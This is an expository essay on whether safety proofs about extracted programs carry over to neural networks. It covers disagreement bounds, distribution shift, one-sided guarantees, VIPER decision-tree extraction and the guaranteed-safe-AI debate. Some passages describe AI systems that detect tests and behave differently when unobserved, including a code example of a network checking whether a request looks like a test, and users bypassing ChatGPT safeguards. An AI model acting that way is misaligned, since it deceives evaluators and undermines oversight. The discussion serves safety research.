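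The first step can be fairly easy, because people can read a short program and solvers can analyse it. But the conclusion follows only if the match preserves S, and the kind of match needed for that depends on S.

### Claims about average behaviour

Suppose a network reads messages and allows or blocks each one, and S says that it rarely allows a dangerous message. Let v be the share of messages on which an extracted program makes this mistake, and δ the share on which the program and the network disagree, both for the same distribution. Whenever the network allows a dangerous message, either the program allows it too or the two disagree. Therefore

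network's violation rate ≤ v + δ

If v is 0.2% and δ is 0.1%, the network allows a dangerous message at most 0.3% of the time. The rate reaches 0.3% if every disagreement is a dangerous message that only the network allows. In practice δ comes from testing, so the conclusion is only as certain as the 3/n bound on δ.

Even if the program never makes a mistake, the bound is still δ. To claim that the network allows fewer than one dangerous message in a million, a tester needs about three million comparisons without a disagreement. Three million direct tests of the network would support the same claim without a program, as long as someone can tell which messages are dangerous. The program saves work mainly when judging an output takes much more work than comparing two outputs.

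The comparison must also cover the outputs that S is about. For example, agreement on the top answer does not support a claim about the network's confidence.

Some claims compare two inputs, such as the fairness claim that changing an applicant's gender rarely changes the decision. The network's decision can change only if the program's does too, or if the two disagree on the original or the altered application. The bound on how often the network's decision changes becomes v + δ₁ + δ₂, where v is how often the program's decision changes, and δ₁ and δ₂ are the disagreement rates on original and altered applications. Altered applications may be unlike any in the original test set, so δ₂ needs to be measured separately.

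### When the inputs change

If the inputs in use come from a different distribution, the disagreement rate can rise. Let w be the largest ratio of an input's new probability to its old one. Adding up the new probabilities of all the inputs on which program and network disagree gives

new disagreement rate = Σ P_new(x) ≤ Σ w · P_old(x) = wδ

The network's violation rate on the new inputs is then at most the program's rate on those inputs plus wδ.

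A δ of 0.1% allows a whole class of failures. Suppose 0.01% of test messages are in Welsh. The network could disagree with the program on every one of them, and that would account for only a tenth of the allowed 0.1%. A sample of 3,000 random test messages would include no Welsh ones about 74% of the time.

Now suppose that 5% of messages in use are in Welsh and nothing else changes. Each Welsh message is 500 times as likely as before, so the bound is 500 × 0.1% = 50%. The real disagreement rate could reach about 5.1%, with 5% from Welsh messages and just under 0.1% from the rest. The bound is much higher because it allows for the possibility that every disagreement is on a message that became 500 times as likely. Someone who knows which class has grown can get a tighter bound by testing that class separately. After 300 Welsh messages without a disagreement, the 3/n limit for Welsh is 1%,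 which adds only 0.05% to the overall rate.

An attacker who finds one bad input can send it every time. The ratio w is then one divided by that input's probability in testing, which can be so large that the bound is useless. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months before its release. Users got round its safeguards within a day. A network can behave in rare ways that no realistic amount of sampling will find. The paper also warns that a system might detect features found only in tests and behave differently when they are missing. Inputs without those features have a probability of zero in testing, so no finite w covers them.

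### Claims that something never happens

Showing that the program never does something supports the same claim about the network only if there is no input on which the network does it and the program doesn't. Proving that the two are equivalent on every input would be sufficient, but the claim doesn't require it.

Suppose a program calculates a maximum dose of a drug for each patient, and a proof shows that this maximum is always safe. A network chooses the actual dose. To rule out overdoses, it is enough that the network's dose never exceeds the program's maximum. The network could choose a lower dose for every patient, which would make its match accuracy 0%, and the claim would still hold. (A claim that the dose is never too low would need a separate check in the other direction.)

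In general, let A(x) be the set of outputs that the program's guarantee allows on input x, all of them safe. The network is safe if

N(x) ∈ A(x) for every x in the domain

where N(x) is the network's output. This is a one-sided guarantee, because it limits only disagreements in the dangerous direction.

An ε-equivalence proof also establishes safety if the program leaves enough margin. If the program's dose is always at least 2 units below the safe limit and the network's dose is always within 1 unit of the program's, the network never exceeds the limit. But a network fails ε-equivalence if it differs from the program by more than ε, even if it differs only on the safe side. For example, the small network that approximated |x| with two ReLUs failed ε-equivalence at 0.05 because its output could be 0.1 too low, but apart from rounding its output was never too high. A solver could therefore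 prove the one-sided claim with no tolerance.

Formal-methods researchers call a model that covers everything that can happen, and possibly more, a sound overapproximation. *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) explains that such a model must be accurate but need not be exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is accurate if the temperature never reaches 50.

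A one-sided guarantee still has to hold on every input. Solvers have proved such guarantees only for small networks or small regions of inputs, and the safety claim then covers only those. Even a proof over all inputs can fall short of a "never" claim. The cubic proofs by Gross and colleagues left nearly 5% of inputs unproved on average. They support a claim about average behaviour on uniformly random inputs, without sampling error, but they don't rule out a failure on any of the unproved inputs.

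### Claims about how the network decides

If a program and a network agree on every input the network will ever receive, and nobody changes the weights, the program correctly predicts what the network does even if the two compute it by different steps. The difference matters if someone retrains the network, reads its activations to monitor it, or wants to predict its behaviour on inputs that the comparison didn't cover.

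Here is an extracted program that decides whether to refuse a request, followed by the calculation inside an invented network.

```python
def program(request):
    return dangerous(request)

def network(request):
    watched = looks_like_a_test(request)
    return dangerous(request) and (watched or not watched)
```

The network and the program both refuse exactly the dangerous requests, so comparing their outputs can't distinguish them. But only the network checks whether it is being tested. If further training removed its `not watched` term, the network would refuse dangerous requests only when they looked like tests, which nobody could have predicted by reading the program.

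Some safety properties refer to internal states. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss requiring an AI system never to give advice that it "believes" to be harmful. This avoids the need to predict the consequences of the advice, but checking the requirement means finding the system's beliefs. A variable called `believes_harmful` in the extracted program doesn't show that the network has a corresponding internal state. The evidence has to come from interventions on the network's activations, with controls for the false positives that flexible alignment maps can produce.

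It is harder to show that a network doesn't use a variable, such as `watched`, than to show that it does, because interventions test only the variables researchers propose.

### Running the program instead

All these difficulties concern the second step of the inference, which is showing that the program matches the network. Running the program in place of the network makes that step unnecessary, because the proof then applies to the system in use.

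Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, did this with a method called VIPER. They started with networks trained by reinforcement learning, which learn to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible. VIPER turns such a network into a decision tree:

1. Run the network in the first round, or the latest tree in later rounds, and record the situations that come up and the action the network would choose in each.
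2. Add these to the earlier records and sample from them, favouring situations where a wrong action could cost a lot of future reward.
3. Train a new tree on the sample and repeat. At the end, keep the tree that does best in validation.

Running the tree during extraction is important because its mistakes can lead to situations that the network would never reach.

VIPER weights the situations because match accuracy can be a poor measure of performance. Bastani and colleagues show this with a player who starts in the middle of a row of squares. In one version, the best route goes eight squares left and then down, for a reward of 30, while the far right end is worth 29.5. A program that always goes left agrees with the best policy on nine of its ten moves but misses the turn and earns nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees on nine of its ten moves and earns 29.5.

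The researchers tried to prove that an extracted tree never loses a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to keep a ball from hitting the bottom of the screen. Both the network and a tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in tests. For the proof, the researchers had to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument would then apply each time the ball returned, so the proof would cover a game of any length.

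The solver Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues fixed this in two ways, by adding a node that chose a safer action and by making the paddle slightly longer. For each fix, Z3 then proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

The original network didn't fail on this counterexample, so extraction had introduced a fault, though the researchers couldn't tell whether the network failed on others. They found the fault through the proof, without comparing the program with the network. When the program runs in place of the network, a mismatch can only make it perform worse at the task, since the proof would reveal any danger the mismatch creates. The loss can be small, even on a harder task. A tree with 9,757 nodes earned about 4% less reward than the network for making a simulated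 two-legged cheetah run.

The proof depends on knowing how the game works. Bastani and colleagues couldn't prove that their tree for the original Atari version of Pong never loses, because they had no model of that game's dynamics. For balancing a pole on a moving cart, they used a linear approximation of the motion and proved only that the pole stays up for the first ten steps.

A program can also be easy to verify but hard to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that people can't work through VIPER's deep trees by hand. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that these trees don't make the best trade-off between size and performance, so some of that complexity is avoidable.

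When no program performs well enough to replace the network, engineers can keep the network and check each output. The system uses N(x) if it lies in the allowed set A(x) and otherwise falls back on a simpler program. This enforces the one-sided guarantee during use, so nobody has to prove it for the network in advance. Ammann describes a version for machines, in which an advanced controller runs the machine only while a simpler backup could still bring it back to safety.

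### Proposals to extract and then prove

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to apply this approach to the most powerful AI. They argue that neural networks are valuable because they learn well, and that ordinary software could run what they have learned just as efficiently. They propose training a network on a task, extracting the algorithm it learned, and deploying that algorithm as proof-carrying code, which comes with a proof that it meets a specification. AI systems would write the code and the proof, but humans would stay in charge of the specification, and AI would not write the proof checker. Checking a proof is easy even though finding one can be very hard, and the proof language Metamath has a checker only 300 lines long.

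Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe systems the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They argue that computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI might find. But a proof can exist and still be far too long to use, like the brute-force proof for networks that find the largest of 20 numbers.

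Dalrymple and colleagues propose a broader family of methods, which they call guaranteed safe AI. Each method has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI system against both. One way to do this check is to extract code from the network. Another is to check the system's outputs, which works even if nobody understands the network.

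The world model is necessary because a proof about outputs alone can't establish what those outputs will cause. It also adds a source of error. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1%, the guaranteed probability of safety over 1,000 steps is only about 37%, even though the proof is correct.

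### Critics and replies

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects to these proposals partly because even a language model with a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools. Omohundro, in a comment on Ammann's essay, agrees that proofs about the weights of transformers are unlikely to be practical. He would instead require the AI to submit a proof with each solution, and a "gatekeeper" would check the proof before the solution could have any effect. This answers the objection but makes extraction unnecessary, since the proof can be checked without knowing how the network works.

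Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that explicit software will do as well as machine learning at what machine learning does best. The evidence so far supports him for language models. The Python programs that Hayes and colleagues substituted for attention patterns covered only a small part of each model and still raised perplexity. VIPER's results show that extraction can work well for simple control tasks with a few measured inputs.

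His third objection is that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model fits the world. Ammann replies that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. The model can overstate the dangers as long as it leaves none out, and engineers can monitor the system in use and switch to a backup if events depart from the model. In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that models like this could be both sound and informative enough to be useful. He adds that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That seems too strong, since the guarantee depends on the model and monitoring can reveal when the model is wrong. But his main challenge, to produce a convincing demonstration, was fair.

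The two sides also disagree about machines that synthesize DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that such machines should not operate without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds objected that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answered that he and Tegmark meant a proof that the machine makes only sequences on a list already approved by a biosafety board. That is much more achievable, but the proof then covers only whether the machine keeps to the list, and the board has to judge which sequences are safe.

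Ammann suggests an overapproximation instead. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could check that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell, without simulating a whole body. She acknowledges that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and that it is beyond current capabilities.

### Specifying harm

The board's list works because "on the list" has an exact meaning. The first step of the inference is harder when the claim is about harm, which has no exact meaning. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on the person and the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. People also disagree about borderline cases.

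A designer could replace harm with something easier to measure, such as whether the advice contains certain instructions. But a measure that usually tracks harm may stop tracking it once a capable system starts optimizing for it (Goodhart's law). If the specification is instead learned from human judgements, many different specifications can fit the same data, and the result is usually another network that nobody can read. If S is a poor stand-in for harm, then even when the program and the network are perfectly equivalent, a proof that the program satisfies S shows only that the network satisfies S, not that it avoids harm.

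Dalrymple and colleagues reply that other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the system should do. They suggest using AI to criticize proposed specifications and find cases where two of them differ. They also list properties that are easier to state, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials. Ammann accepts that these methods are poorly suited to making chatbots safe and recommends them for areas that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

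Proofs about ordinary software have become much easier to produce since this debate began. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) agrees that AI has brought formal verification into the mainstream, but warns that verified systems can still have bugs. These advances in proof don't make it easier to extract a program from a large network or to define harm.

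The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has changed its plans in response to this progress. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple started, originally aimed to show that powerful AI could work behind gatekeepers. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved so quickly that training specialized ones no longer seemed worthwhile. He suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann reports that the programme moved £18 million from training models to building verification tools. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

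Ammann expects that as AI takes over proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which humans will have to check. She adds that anyone relying on a proof needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system at hand. If the proof is about an extracted program, they need to know whether the program or the original network is running. If it is the network, they also need evidence that the program matches it closely enough to support the safety claim.
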